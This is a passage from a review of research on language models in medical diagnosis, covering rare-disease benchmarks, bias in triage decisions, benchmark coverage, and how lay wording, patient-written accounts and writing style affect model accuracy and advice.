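However, *One Score, Two Decisions* cites RareArena, a 2026 benchmark on which accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer. Its creators instead linked accuracy to how often a disease appears in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. RareArena takes its cases from published reports, so even its rarest diseases have some coverage in the literature. Neither study separates the effect of a disease's rarity from the effect of how well known it is. MoBayes attributes a similar weakness to the frequency of diseases in medical text, but it does not settle the question either.

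Performance also seems to depend on how typical the patient is. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the notes of 145 hospital patients whose rare diseases medical students had confirmed. These patients had about 128 recorded findings each, far more than in earlier rare-disease tests. The researchers gave five open models the findings in standard terms and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the right disease first for 20.3% of 192 diagnoses and in its top ten for 40.1%.

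The models had to name rare diseases, so common ones cannot have displaced the right answers. Patients whose disease the models listed had more of its documented findings than patients whose disease they missed. Even the missed patients usually had at least one such finding, so Eiz AlDin and colleagues attribute most failures to poor ranking rather than missing information. One matching finding is weak evidence for that conclusion, since some findings occur in more than 1,000 rare diseases.

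### A diagnosis program based on word counts

*Counting Clues* approaches fame more directly, by testing how well a program can diagnose from word counts alone. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads an exam question without its answer options and extracts five short clinical concepts, such as "double vision" or "drooping eyelid". It also marks any that the question says are absent, and the program ignores those.
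2. A search tool counts how often each possible diagnosis appears in a large text collection, and how often it appears within 1,000 tokens of each concept.
3. The program combines the counts into a score for each diagnosis and chooses the highest.

With k concepts, the score for a diagnosis d is:

score(d) = log C(d, x₁) + … + log C(d, xₖ) − (k − 1) log C(d)

C(d) is the number of times the diagnosis appears, and C(d, x) is the number of times it appears near concept x. The program adds 0.001 to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The formula is a simple version of Bayes' rule that treats the findings as independent once the disease is known. It uses how often the text mentions the disease as the base rate, so the program scores well-known diseases as if they were common.

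Suppose the text mentions disease A a million times and disease B 10,000 times, and each of the patient's findings appears near 1% of the mentions of A and 10% of the mentions of B. A single finding then appears near 10,000 mentions of A and 1,000 of B, which favours A by ten to one. Each further finding multiplies B's odds by ten, so two findings make the diseases equally likely and three favour B by ten to one. A program like this will therefore favour well-known diseases most when a patient mentions only one or two symptoms.

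The researchers compared the program with language models trained on the same text collection or a close copy of it. They used 719 five-option diagnosis questions from MedQA and 639 four-option ones from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions.

| Questions | Text collection | Counting program | Language model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Dolma | 46.7% | OLMo 7B: 44.1% | 20% |
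| MedQA | RedPajama | 44.5% | LLaMA 65B: 47.0% | 20% |
| MedMCQA | Dolma | 52.7% | OLMo 7B: 54.9% | 25% |

Similar scores do not prove that OLMo or LLaMA diagnoses in the same way as the program. If OLMo were doing the same calculation as the program, the two should mostly succeed on the same questions. On MedQA, both were right on 24.8% of the questions, compared with about 20.6% expected by chance.

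Despite the small overlap, OLMo might still rely on word associations in its training text, as the models in Cross-Care partly did. The program could miss these associations because it reduces a long case to five phrases and matches them exactly, whereas a language model can use the whole case and recognise synonyms.

The comparison also uses old, fairly weak models. Diyasena and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, even in its faster mode, answered about 95% of the questions in a British specialist exam correctly. The two exams differ, but a program that gets fewer than half of MedQA's diagnosis questions right does not account for most of such a high score.

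Synonym mapping can help the program because it matches exact phrases. In one question, a patient with very high blood pressure had a "throbbing headache", a phrase that never appeared near the correct answer, "hypertensive emergency". When the researchers added counts for "pulsatile headache", "pounding headache" and "vascular headache", the correct answer rose from fourth place to first.

### Too few diagnoses and too many

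Models sometimes err towards rejecting a diagnosis. In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models measurements from intensive-care patients' first 24 hours and asked whether each patient had a particular diagnosis, out of 200 in all. GPT-4o accepted the diagnosis for 50% of the patients who had it and rejected it for 85% of those who did not. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 36% and 80%. The researchers call this a bias towards "healthy" predictions, although all the patients were in intensive care and "healthy" means only that a patient does not have the named disease.

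The researchers also tested the models on pairs of patients chosen to make the task harder. In some pairs, the patients had similar measurements but only one had the disease, and GPT-4o judged both correctly 37% of the time. In others, both patients had the disease but their measurements differed greatly, and GPT-4o recognised it in both only 30% of the time. The models had looked more reliable when scored on individual patients.

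Part of the bias comes from the confidence threshold the models use to answer yes. Lowering this threshold from 0.5 to between 0.43 and 0.48 increased the share of patients with the disease whom the models recognised by 10 to 15 percentage points, but also produced more false alarms. Some of the remaining misses may be unavoidable, because the diagnosis codes cover the whole intensive-care stay and the evidence for some diagnoses may not have appeared on the first day.

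Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Affective-ROPTester*, found the opposite bias in retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of babies born early. They gave models the Chinese-language admission notes of 331 babies and asked them to rate each baby's risk as low, medium or high. The correct rating was low if the baby turned out to have no disease, medium if the disease was mild and high if it was severe. With only a basic instruction, GPT-4o rated none of the 112 low-risk babies as low-risk and rated 92.79% of the medium-risk babies as high-risk. Its overall accuracy was 34%, about what guessing would achieve.

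In one example, GPT-4o's explanation classed babies as high-risk if they were born before 30 weeks or weighed less than 1.5 kg. The study used limits of 28 weeks and 1 kg. Adding these limits and the known risk factors to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 54% and that of the open model Qwen-2.5 from 39% to 61%. GPT-4o had read the baby's age and weight correctly in the example, so standardising the wording of the notes would not have prevented its mistake.

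The test set had almost equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-risk babies, although only 331 of the 3,922 original records (8%) were high-risk. On a set with unequal numbers of each, Qwen-2.5's accuracy with the basic instruction fell to 19%. Overrating risk lowers accuracy more when few patients are at high risk, and a balanced test can hide this.

The researchers also varied the emotional tone of the prompt. The model rated 77% of low-risk babies as high-risk under a pessimistic prompt, compared with 21% under an optimistic one. They attribute this difference to emotion, but the optimistic prompt described a doctor who "believes that most cases can successfully avoid retinopathy", which also implies that the disease is uncommon. The improvement may have come from this base-rate information as much as from the tone.

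The two studies differ in their patients, questions and data format, so comparing them doesn't explain why the bias changes direction. They do show that applying the same correction everywhere is risky. An instruction to take disease more seriously might reduce the missed diagnoses in intensive care but would probably make the eye-disease ratings worse.

### Error types in newer models

Diyasena and colleagues put 193 questions from the British exam to GPT-5.2 three times in each of two modes, Instant and Thinking. Of the 1,158 answers, 46 were wrong. Two reviewers, who did not know which mode had produced each answer, sorted the errors by main cause.

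| Main cause of error | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting or misreading the question | 9 | 3 |
| Availability bias | 7 | 4 |
| Adding an unnecessary diagnosis, test or treatment | 4 | 2 |
| Confirmation bias | 3 | 2 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 16 |

Reviewers attributed 11 of the 46 errors to availability bias, the category closest to over-focus, and 12 to misreading the question. Both faults therefore persist in a fairly recent model, though each affects only about 1% of its answers. The misread questions were in standard exam language, so they don't show how GPT-5.2 handles lay wording. The numbers are too small to compare the two modes reliably, especially as the 11 availability errors came from no more than five questions. The reviewers also had to infer the cause of each error from the model's explanation.

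Software can help locate such errors in an explanation. In *VeriLLMed*, Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to answer 530 MedQA diagnosis questions and set out its reasoning as a chain of medical concepts. Their program compares each chain with a knowledge graph, a network that links diseases and symptoms by their known relationships. It checks for three faults: the model leaves out a concept that would have pointed to the right diagnosis, makes a link the graph does not support, or takes a valid step towards concepts that cannot lead to the right diagnosis.

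The last of these, which the researchers call a branch error, can be a sign of over-focus. Itching, for example, can come from liver disease as well as skin disease. If a patient with liver disease had itching and the model considered only skin diseases, each step might be medically valid, but the model would never reach the right answer. The program could flag this error but could not show whether the model had given skin disease too much weight, because the graph's links do not record how common each disease is. The program may also mark a sound step as an error if the graph lacks the relevant link.

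### Which diseases the tests cover

A test needs enough cases of a disease to show whether a model over-focuses on it or neglects it. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined 18,707 health queries from members of the public in six widely used benchmarks. GPT-5.2 labelled the queries, and two doctors checked a sample and judged 97% of its labels reasonable.

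| Condition | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 365 | 2.0% |
| Diabetes | 244 | 1.3% |
| High blood pressure | 139 | 0.7% |
| Malaria | 39 | 0.21% |
| Tuberculosis | 25 | 0.13% |

Malaria and tuberculosis together kill more than 1.8 million people a year, mostly in poorer countries, but 96.4% of the queries are in English. Some of this imbalance would be reasonable in a test meant only for users in the United States, where malaria is rare, but it is a serious gap in a test of models that people use worldwide.

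Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks cannot show whether models do worse on the missing topics. For example, if a model answered 80% of the 39 malaria queries well, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. The overall score would be even less informative, because failing every malaria query would lower it by only 0.21 points.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and judged 37 of them insufficiently diverse or representative. It also found that 49 did nothing to address the risk that their questions had leaked into models' training data. A model that has seen a question before may recall the answer without weighing the clinical findings. If the leaked questions mostly concern diseases that exam writers favour, the scores will exaggerate how well the model diagnoses those diseases in new patients.

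## Genetic conditions described in textbook and patient language

Tests of rare-disease diagnosis often give models the patient's findings in standard terms, which few patients would use. In 2024, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), led by Kendall Flaharty, compared how models handle textbook terms, lay terms and patients' own accounts in a study published in the *American Journal of Human Genetics*.

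### Three ways of describing a condition

NIH's *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions* (2024) describes a study of 63 genetic conditions. Some were well known, such as sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis, and many were rare. For each condition, the researchers took three to five common symptoms from textbooks and other reference works and put them into a fixed question: "I have X, Y and Z symptoms. What's the most likely genetic condition?"

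They then replaced the medical terms with everyday ones, so that a child with "macrocephaly" became a child with "a big head". Finally, they asked patients at the Clinical Center, NIH's research hospital, to write briefly about their conditions and symptoms. These accounts ranged from a sentence to a few paragraphs and varied much more in style and content than the fixed questions.

The team tested ten models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Inside Precision Medicine. The others included Google's Bard, several smaller open models and one model tuned on medical text. All of them are well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison between the three kinds of description is more likely to remain useful.

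| Description | Conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook terms | 63 chosen conditions | 21% to 90%, with GPT-4 best |
| Lay terms | The same 63 | Lower overall; NIH gives no percentages |
| Patients' own accounts | The patients' conditions | 1% to 21% |

With lay terms, seven of the ten models still did better than a Google search. The fixed question made the task easier than a real consultation, because it stated that the condition was genetic. Most children with big heads have no genetic disease, and a parent would rarely know to ask about one. The test therefore can't show whether a model would suggest genetic diseases too often.

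### Loss from vocabulary and loss from the rest of the account

Let T be a model's accuracy with textbook terms, L its accuracy with lay terms and P its accuracy on patients' own accounts. The total loss has two parts:

T − P = (T − L) + (L − P)

T − L is the loss from vocabulary, because the researchers changed only the terms. L − P is the loss from everything else that changes when patients write for themselves, such as the length and order of the account, how much of it is relevant and which symptoms it includes. Synonym mapping also changes only the terms, so it can recover at most T − L.

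The best scores, 90% and 21%, differ by 69 percentage points. NIH's figures don't show how much each cause contributes to this gap, but Flaharty's description suggests that vocabulary explains little of it. She told Barnes in an *Inside AJHG* interview that she was most excited that models could answer accurately in both medical and lay language. The models had much more difficulty with real patients' accounts.

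pharmaphorum's article on the study, *AI chatbots struggle to interpret patient descriptions*, mistakenly attributes the scores of 1% to 21% to the replacement of medical terms. NIH reports those scores for patients' own accounts. If pharmaphorum were right, vocabulary would explain the whole drop in scores, and a good synonym list might fix it.

Another genetics study, *Development of self-phenotyping tools to empower patients and improve diagnostics* (Shefchek, Ziniel and colleagues, 2024), measured the effect of vocabulary without a language model. The researchers took 742 diagnosed patients from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British DNA-sequencing programme, and ran each case through Exomiser, a program that ranks possible diagnoses. They first used the clinicians' terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, then the closest lay terms. The right diagnosis came first in 81% of cases with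 clinical terms and 76% with lay terms, and was in the top five in 90% and 87% respectively.

If GPT-4 also lost five points, L would be 85%, and the 69 points would divide as follows:

90 − 21 = (90 − 85) + (85 − 21) = 5 + 64

This is only an illustration, because Exomiser also uses the patient's DNA, which may compensate for vaguer symptoms. A language model's score could therefore fall more. But even if lay terms lowered GPT-4's score by 20 points, 49 of the 69 points would still have another cause.

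### Different patients and rarer diseases

The way patients write does not explain the whole 64-point difference, because the medical conditions also changed. Patients at the Clinical Center often have extremely rare diseases, which the models may have had little information about. To check this, the researchers wrote standardised questions about the patients' conditions, and accuracy improved.

Inside Precision Medicine gives figures for what is probably the same comparison. Closed models, whose developers do not release their weights, scored 44% to 55% on clinicians' descriptions of real patients and 7% to 27% on patients' own descriptions. This allows a second rough division of the 69 points:

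| Change | Difference in best scores | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| From textbook questions to clinicians' descriptions | 90 − 55 = 35 points | Rarer conditions and less typical patients |
| From clinicians' descriptions to patients' own accounts | 55 − 21 = 34 points | Vocabulary, length, order, relevance and completeness |

About half of the loss may therefore come from harder cases. This estimate is inexact because the best scores may belong to different models and the two sources report different top scores on patients' accounts. Using Inside Precision Medicine's 27% instead of NIH's 21% reduces the second difference to 28 points. Based on the published ranges, the gap for any single closed model could be anywhere from 17 points (44 − 27) to 48 (55 − 7).

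A change of cases could plausibly cause a loss of 35 points. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 15 studies and found that language models put the right disease first in 52.0% of cases on the RareBench benchmark but only 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store. Diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million make up about 29% of RareBench and 53% of the Phenopacket Store. The systems tested on the two benchmarks also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

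Real cases can also differ from textbook descriptions, as Flaharty notes. A standardised question listing the usual features of a condition would be easier to answer than even a perfect account of a patient who lacked two of them. Rewording the patient's account could not remove this difference without inventing symptoms.

The study may also have underestimated the difficulty for people still looking for a diagnosis. Its patients wrote about conditions they knew they had, and may have learned from their doctors which symptoms mattered and what to call them.

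### Detail that lay terms lose

Synonym mapping may not fully recover even the loss caused by vocabulary. "Macrocephaly" means that a child's head circumference is well above the normal range for their age, but "a big head" may just be a parent's impression. Replacing the phrase with the medical term doesn't supply the measurement.

Many clinical terms have no everyday equivalent. *Expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) knowledge base and resources* reports that when researchers added lay synonyms to the ontology, about 36% of its terms received at least one. Where a term had none, Shefchek and colleagues used the closest lay term in the hierarchy, which can be less specific. For example, "lower limb amyotrophy" (wasting of the leg muscles) does not specify the part of the leg furthest from the trunk, as "distal lower limb amyotrophy" does.

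The gaps are smaller for features that people can see. Of the findings associated with limb malformations present from birth, 59% had a lay term, compared with 28% for other diseases. A patient could describe an unusually short finger but would have more trouble describing a disease that shows up mainly in blood tests. The effect of lay wording on accuracy may therefore depend a good deal on which conditions a study includes.

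Shefchek and colleagues also simulated incomplete and partly irrelevant accounts. They created 20 imaginary patients for each of 7,344 genetic diseases, starting with the findings that had lay terms. They removed 20% of these findings, made 10% of them less precise and added unrelated findings until those made up 23% of the final list. A matching program then compared each patient with every disease.

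The researchers measured the result by the area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that the right disease scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Their program scored 0.991. *Realization of a Standard of Care for Rare Diseases Using Patient-Engaged Phenotyping* (Holm, 2026), the data record for the same project, reports 0.957 with a different matching method. With 7,343 wrong diseases, even these high scores mean that an average of about 66 and 316 of them, respectively, would rank above the right one.

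The project then asked 282 real patients, or their parents, to complete one or both of two online surveys. In one, they described symptoms, and the descriptions were matched to standard terms. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice answers agreed better with the profile expected for the patient's disease. This fits the idea that patients' accounts omit symptoms as well as medical terms, since a direct question can prompt someone to mention a symptom they would otherwise leave out.

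### Rambling accounts in the Fuzzy Speech benchmark

The NIH study can't separate the effects of length, order and relevance, because each patient wrote only one account. In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) took sets of symptoms from a public dataset and had a language model write three accounts of the same illness from each: a short, clear one, a "medium noise" one of 80 to 220 words and a "heavy noise" one of 150 to 390 words. This produced 3,600 sets of three.

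They trained three models to choose a diagnosis from the clear versions and then tested them on all three kinds.

| Model | Clear | Medium noise | Heavy noise | Loss from clear to heavy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.3% | 86.7% | 79.2% | 19.1 |
| ClinicalBERT | 97.9% | 83.8% | 86.2% | 11.7 |
| Flan-T5 | 97.1% | 92.5% | 87.1% | 10.0 |

Every model did worse on the noisy accounts. However, ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on hospital notes, did slightly better with heavy noise than with medium noise, so longer and messier text was not always harder.

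Vocabulary probably explains little of this loss, because even the clear versions use everyday words. In the published example, a patient with psoriasis, a skin disease, says "My nails have developed dents", where a dermatologist would probably write "nail pitting". The noisy versions add hesitations and digressions, including ones about a sunburn at the beach and a cat called Whiskers.

The patient-language versions also change the medical facts. The heavy version of the psoriasis case adds terrible itching and hives, and the patient wonders about pollen. A model that answered "allergy" might be responding reasonably to these additions. Translating the account into clinical terms would keep the misleading symptoms and might make them look more certain. A fair test of style alone has to keep the symptoms the same in every version.

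The results are also a poor guide to modern chatbots. BERT and ClinicalBERT have only hundreds of millions of parameters. The researchers trained all three models only on clear accounts, so part of the loss may be due to the lack of rambling text in their training data. A model trained on a wide range of online writing would have had far more of it.

In their review of earlier work, Mama and colleagues themselves report that larger models already understand many colloquial expressions, such as "sugar is high" for raised blood glucose and "pins and needles" for paraesthesia (tingling). They suggest that models learn these links from forums, question-and-answer sites and health articles written in everyday language. A synonym list would therefore add little for these phrases.

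This evidence consists of examples and earlier studies, not a measured success rate. Mama and colleagues warn that models can still misinterpret unusual slang and rare dialect phrases. They also cite findings that irrelevant details can mislead a model. For example, a remark that a patient is "anxious about her symptoms" might lead the model to favour a psychological explanation, even if it interprets every word correctly.

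### Studies of newer models

Later studies have tested newer models, but on different tasks. Benjamin Solomon, the senior author of the NIH study, co-wrote *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026), which tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 100 multiple-choice questions in English and Turkish. The study did not ask the models to diagnose patients from the patients' own accounts.

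Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 15 studies from research up to February 2026. They list the inputs as clinical text, standard terms, or standard terms with other patient data, and do not identify any as written by patients. Accuracy was 47.3% with clinical text and 39.6% with standard terms, but the difference was not statistically significant. Free text therefore does not seem to be an obstacle in itself, although the studies used different cases and the reviewers rated all of them at high risk of bias.

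Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, tested models on 4,917 cases in ten languages and found similar performance across them. Translation changes the words but not the clinical findings, so this result is consistent with changes in vocabulary reducing performance only slightly. But the cases used standard medical terms in each language, which are easier to match than a patient's own phrases.

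More recently, *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reported that clinical language models are less accurate when patients describe their illness themselves.

A model may be more likely to reach the right diagnosis through a conversation than from a single message. *LLM-supported self-diagnosis and self-treatment of familial Mediterranean fever* (Pauz, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 34-year-old man who had suffered attacks of fever and abdominal pain since early childhood. Doctors had investigated for almost three decades without finding a single explanation. Over repeated exchanges in June 2025, the model DeepSeek narrowed the possibilities towards familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease. The man arranged a genetic test and began taking colchicine, the drug the model had discussed, without first seeing a specialist. His attacks stopped, but his liver enzymes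 rose. One success cannot show how often such conversations lead to the right diagnosis, but this patient, unlike those in the NIH study, could add to his account as the model's suggestions changed.

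## Slang, typos and low-literacy phrasing

The style of a patient's message can affect a model's advice even when the symptoms stay the same. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered patients' messages in nine ways in *The Medium is the Message* (2025) and found that models often changed their advice about whether to seek care.

### Nine ways of altering a message

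The messages came from two collections. OncQA pairs questions from invented cancer patients with short medical records that GPT-4 wrote, and r/AskaDocs contains health questions from Reddit users. The researchers removed cases in which gender matters medically, such as ovarian cancer, which left 61 cases from OncQA and 147 from r/AskaDocs. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 (with 8 and 70 billion parameters) and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

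Each model replied to every message three times in free text. Llama 3 8B then extracted three yes-or-no decisions from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they needed a further resource such as a laboratory test or referral.

In one OncQA case, a 51-year-old woman on two immunotherapy drugs for melanoma (a skin cancer) has a new rash and asks whether the treatment caused it. Gourabathina and colleagues print all nine versions of the case.

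| Alteration | Part of the altered text |
|---|---|
| Gender swapped | "51-year-old male" |
| Gender removed | "51-year-old individual" |
| Uncertain | "I think I've developed a rash on my arms and legs" |
| Colourful | "Oh god, I've developed a rash on my arms and legs" |
| Exclamation marks | "over the past few days!" |
| Typos | "over the pastV feWw days" |
| Extra spaces | "I've dev male eloped a rash" |
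| Lower case | "i've developed a rash" |
| Upper case | "I'VE DEVELOPED A RASH" |

Llama 3 8B wrote the first four versions, and simple rules produced the rest. The colourful version includes the question "Is this really a side effect of my treatment", which adds a little doubt. The alterations are therefore mostly stylistic, but they can also change the meaning slightly.

### What the 7 to 9% figure measures

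According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the models showed a "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions" for all nine alterations. The paper's own figure measures something different. The researchers counted how often a decision changed in either direction, then subtracted the changes that occur when a model answers the same message twice:

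excess change = (share of decisions that differ after the alteration) − (share that differ on a repeat run)

The result is an increase in percentage points, not a relative increase. It includes patients for whom a model's advice changed from staying at home to seeking care. Separate figures cover only the changes towards home care.

| Decision about managing at home | Average of the nine alterations | Colourful language |
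|---|---|---|
| Changed in either direction | 7.31 points | 12.93 points |
| Changed towards home care | 4.55 points | 6.52 points |
| Changed towards home care when doctors advised against it | 4.12 points | 5.90 points |

Changes towards home care thus rose by about five points, and wrong ones by about four. The net rise is smaller because some patients moved towards more care. If both rates are shares of all cases, 7.31 − 4.55 = 2.76 points of the extra changes were towards more care, leaving a net rise of 1.8 points towards home care. The published averages differ slightly from the plain means of the nine results, which give a net rise of about zero. For colourful language, the net rise is only 0.1 points.

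The same calculation for clinic visits gives a net fall of four to five points in advice to come in. The models leaned towards less care, but the evidence for this comes mainly from their advice on visits. On home care, the alterations mostly made the advice less consistent. This is still harmful, because an unnecessary appointment for one patient does not help another who is wrongly told to stay at home.

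Colourful language had the largest effect on home-care decisions in the main experiment, but not in a second run with the models' randomness turned off. In that run, decisions changed in 25.5% of cases with colourful language and 32.5% with gender swapped. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers assume that unaltered messages would produce no changes, yet their table gives a baseline of 24%.

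### The difference for female patients

MIT News also reports about 7% more errors for female patients. In the paper, this figure is an example from the messages with extra spaces. It appears to be a difference in percentage points too, because the researchers subtract one sex's rate from the other's.

The printed example of the extra-space test contains the stray word "male" twice, although the patient is a woman. Her "gender removed" record also reads "Gender: male". These may be printing errors. But if the models received the same text, the test changed gender cues as well as spacing, and its 7-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of extra spaces alone.

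Other results also point to a disadvantage for women. Across most alterations, the models changed their advice about visits more often for women, and more often wrongly advised them against coming in. The models changed their decisions about home care more for men, but still wrongly recommended it to a larger share of women.

The researchers also removed gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The best model was right only 55% of the time, but every model's advice differed between the patients it took for men and those it took for women. GPT-4 did not recommend urgent action for any of the cancer patients it took for women. It may have treated their cases as less urgent, or it may have guessed "male" whenever a case looked urgent.

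### Doctors and models with the same altered messages

Doctors may also react to a patient's tone, so a fair test needs a human comparison. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave altered cases to 36 medical students and four models. The students' decisions were more stable than the models' across changes in gender and style. The students also recommended home care more often, by about 37 percentage points. The models almost never recommended it when the researchers asked for a direct yes or no.

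*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with ten qualified doctors and five models. A decision counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three doctors on the original message. The table shows accuracy on the Reddit messages, averaged over the three decisions.

| Reader | Original | Colourful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 88.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
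| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.1% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 69.5% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the doctors on the original messages, but its accuracy fell twice as much as theirs when the language became colourful. Llama and MedGemma lost about as much accuracy as the doctors. The doctors' original score is inflated because their own votes defined the correct answers, so part of their drop would occur even if tone had no effect on them.

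The researchers then kept only cases in which the doctors' majority decision stayed the same after the alteration. Averaged over tone and gender changes, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Qwen 13.0 and MedGemma 1.3. Selecting cases this way makes it less likely that a real change in medical content explains the losses. It can't show that the doctors are more stable, because it excludes every case in which their majority changed.

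Most of these models recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did, and altering the messages often made this more frequent. This is the opposite of the 2025 study's main finding. The two studies used different models and asked for decisions in different ways, and either difference could affect the direction of the result.

Rewording a patient's message changed the models' recommendations in both directions. When a rewrite made a patient with stomach pain after a spicy lunch sound less certain, all five models switched from recommending no test to recommending one. Another patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. The rewrite described "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect, and four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or a test. The doctors' majority decision stayed the same in both cases. Telling a model to be more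 cautious therefore wouldn't fix the problem alone, since it would increase unnecessary tests.

### Health literacy in the MIRA benchmark

Style can also affect how much a model tells the patient. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 60 low-risk health questions, each written in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial style, and with signs of high and low health literacy (the ability to understand and use health information). Three sentence formats and three framings brought the total to 4,320 prompts.

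One high-literacy version asks about the ages for the "9-valent human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine" and its "mechanism of immune protection". The colloquial low-literacy version begins "What ages can people get the 9-type HPV shot", then asks how the shot helps protect the body.

Five models answered every prompt: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), using a checklist of the facts and next steps that each question called for. On a sample of 230 answers, its scores exactly matched human scores 73% to 83% of the time on the three main measures and almost never differed from them by more than a point.

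| Measure | What raises the score | Effect of low-literacy phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Underinformative simplification | Loss of facts the reader needs to judge the situation | +0.117 |
| Completeness | Missing items from the checklist | +0.099 |
| Actionability | Missing or vague next steps | +0.078 |

Low-literacy phrasing made answers less complete and less useful for deciding what to do, but there was no sign that it made them false. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in the 230 sampled answers, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.3%. The models almost never refused to answer or added so many disclaimers that the answer was hard to find.

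The average effect is small, about a seventh of the difference between the best model, DeepSeek (2.16), and the worst, Llama (2.95). In English, citing an official guideline in the question worsened the simplification score by 0.116, almost exactly as much as low-literacy phrasing did. Colloquial style had almost no effect on that score (−0.003), so informality alone doesn't explain the loss. Every model except Llama gave slightly fuller answers to Chinese prompts than to English ones.

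A small average difference can hide larger losses in individual answers. GPT-5.4 scored at least one point worse on the low-literacy version in about 26% of 2,160 matched pairs, and at least two points worse in 53 pairs. It must also have scored better on that version in many other pairs, because the losses total at least 616 points but the net loss was only about 341. Improvements must therefore have offset at least 275 points.

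In one pair, both patients asked in Chinese about choosing foods with a low glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar. GPT-5.4 told the high-literacy patient that "low" means 55 or less and explained how this helps control blood sugar after meals. It left both points out of its answer to the low-literacy patient, though everything in that answer was correct.

Some of the paired questions are not fully equivalent. One is about scoring the "Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7 (GAD-7) scale", a standard questionnaire, while its simpler version mentions only a "7-question checklist" for worry, so the model has to infer which questionnaire the patient means. Someone who asks how a vaccine protects the body has not clearly asked for its immune mechanism. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from models answering the question as the patient worded it.

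### Real posts and a corrective prompt

Xu and colleagues also gave the models 300 real posts, half from Reddit and half from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. They ranked the ten combinations of model and language by the quality of their answers and compared the ranking with that from the artificial prompts. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings. A model that gives thin answers on MIRA therefore tends to give them to real patients. The comparison can't confirm the effect of health literacy, because it compares models and not writers with different levels of literacy.

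The team then wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. It tells the model to adapt its language to the user but keep the medical facts, risk information and next steps the same. It also forbids stock disclaimers and unexplained advice to see a doctor.

| Model | Simplification score before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.323 | 2.139 | −0.184 |
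| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.245 | 2.117 | −0.128 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.947 | 2.883 | −0.064 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.295 | 2.268 | −0.027 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.159 | 2.213 | +0.054 |

The improvements of about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen are relative to their original scores. Actionability improved for all five models. These results are averages over all phrasings, so they do not show whether the prompt narrowed the gap between answers to high- and low-literacy questions.

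DeepSeek's result may reflect a conflict within the test. The prompt tells models not to answer simple questions with complex explanations of mechanisms, but the checklist often requires a mechanism. In an answer about hives, DeepSeek added warning signs and emergency advice but dropped the explanation of how immune cells release histamine. Its actionability improved and its simplification score worsened, although a patient might well prefer the new answer.

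### What spelling correction and term mapping can remove

A model may recognise every word in a message and still change its advice because of how the person writes. In many of these cases, misunderstanding a symptom is unlikely to be the cause. Capital letters and exclamation marks don't change the words, and the sampled answers in MIRA were factually correct even when they left things out. However, neither study tested comprehension directly, and typos or vague terms could also cause real misreadings.

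This matters for input normalisation, which mostly changes words.

| Feature of the message | Effect of normalisation |
|---|---|
| Typos | Spelling correction would remove most of them |
| Extra spaces and unusual capitals | Simple text clean-up would remove them |
| "9-type HPV shot" | Term mapping could supply the standard name |
| "Oh god", "really", "I think", "maybe" | Neither method would change them |
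| The patient's gender | Neither method would change it |

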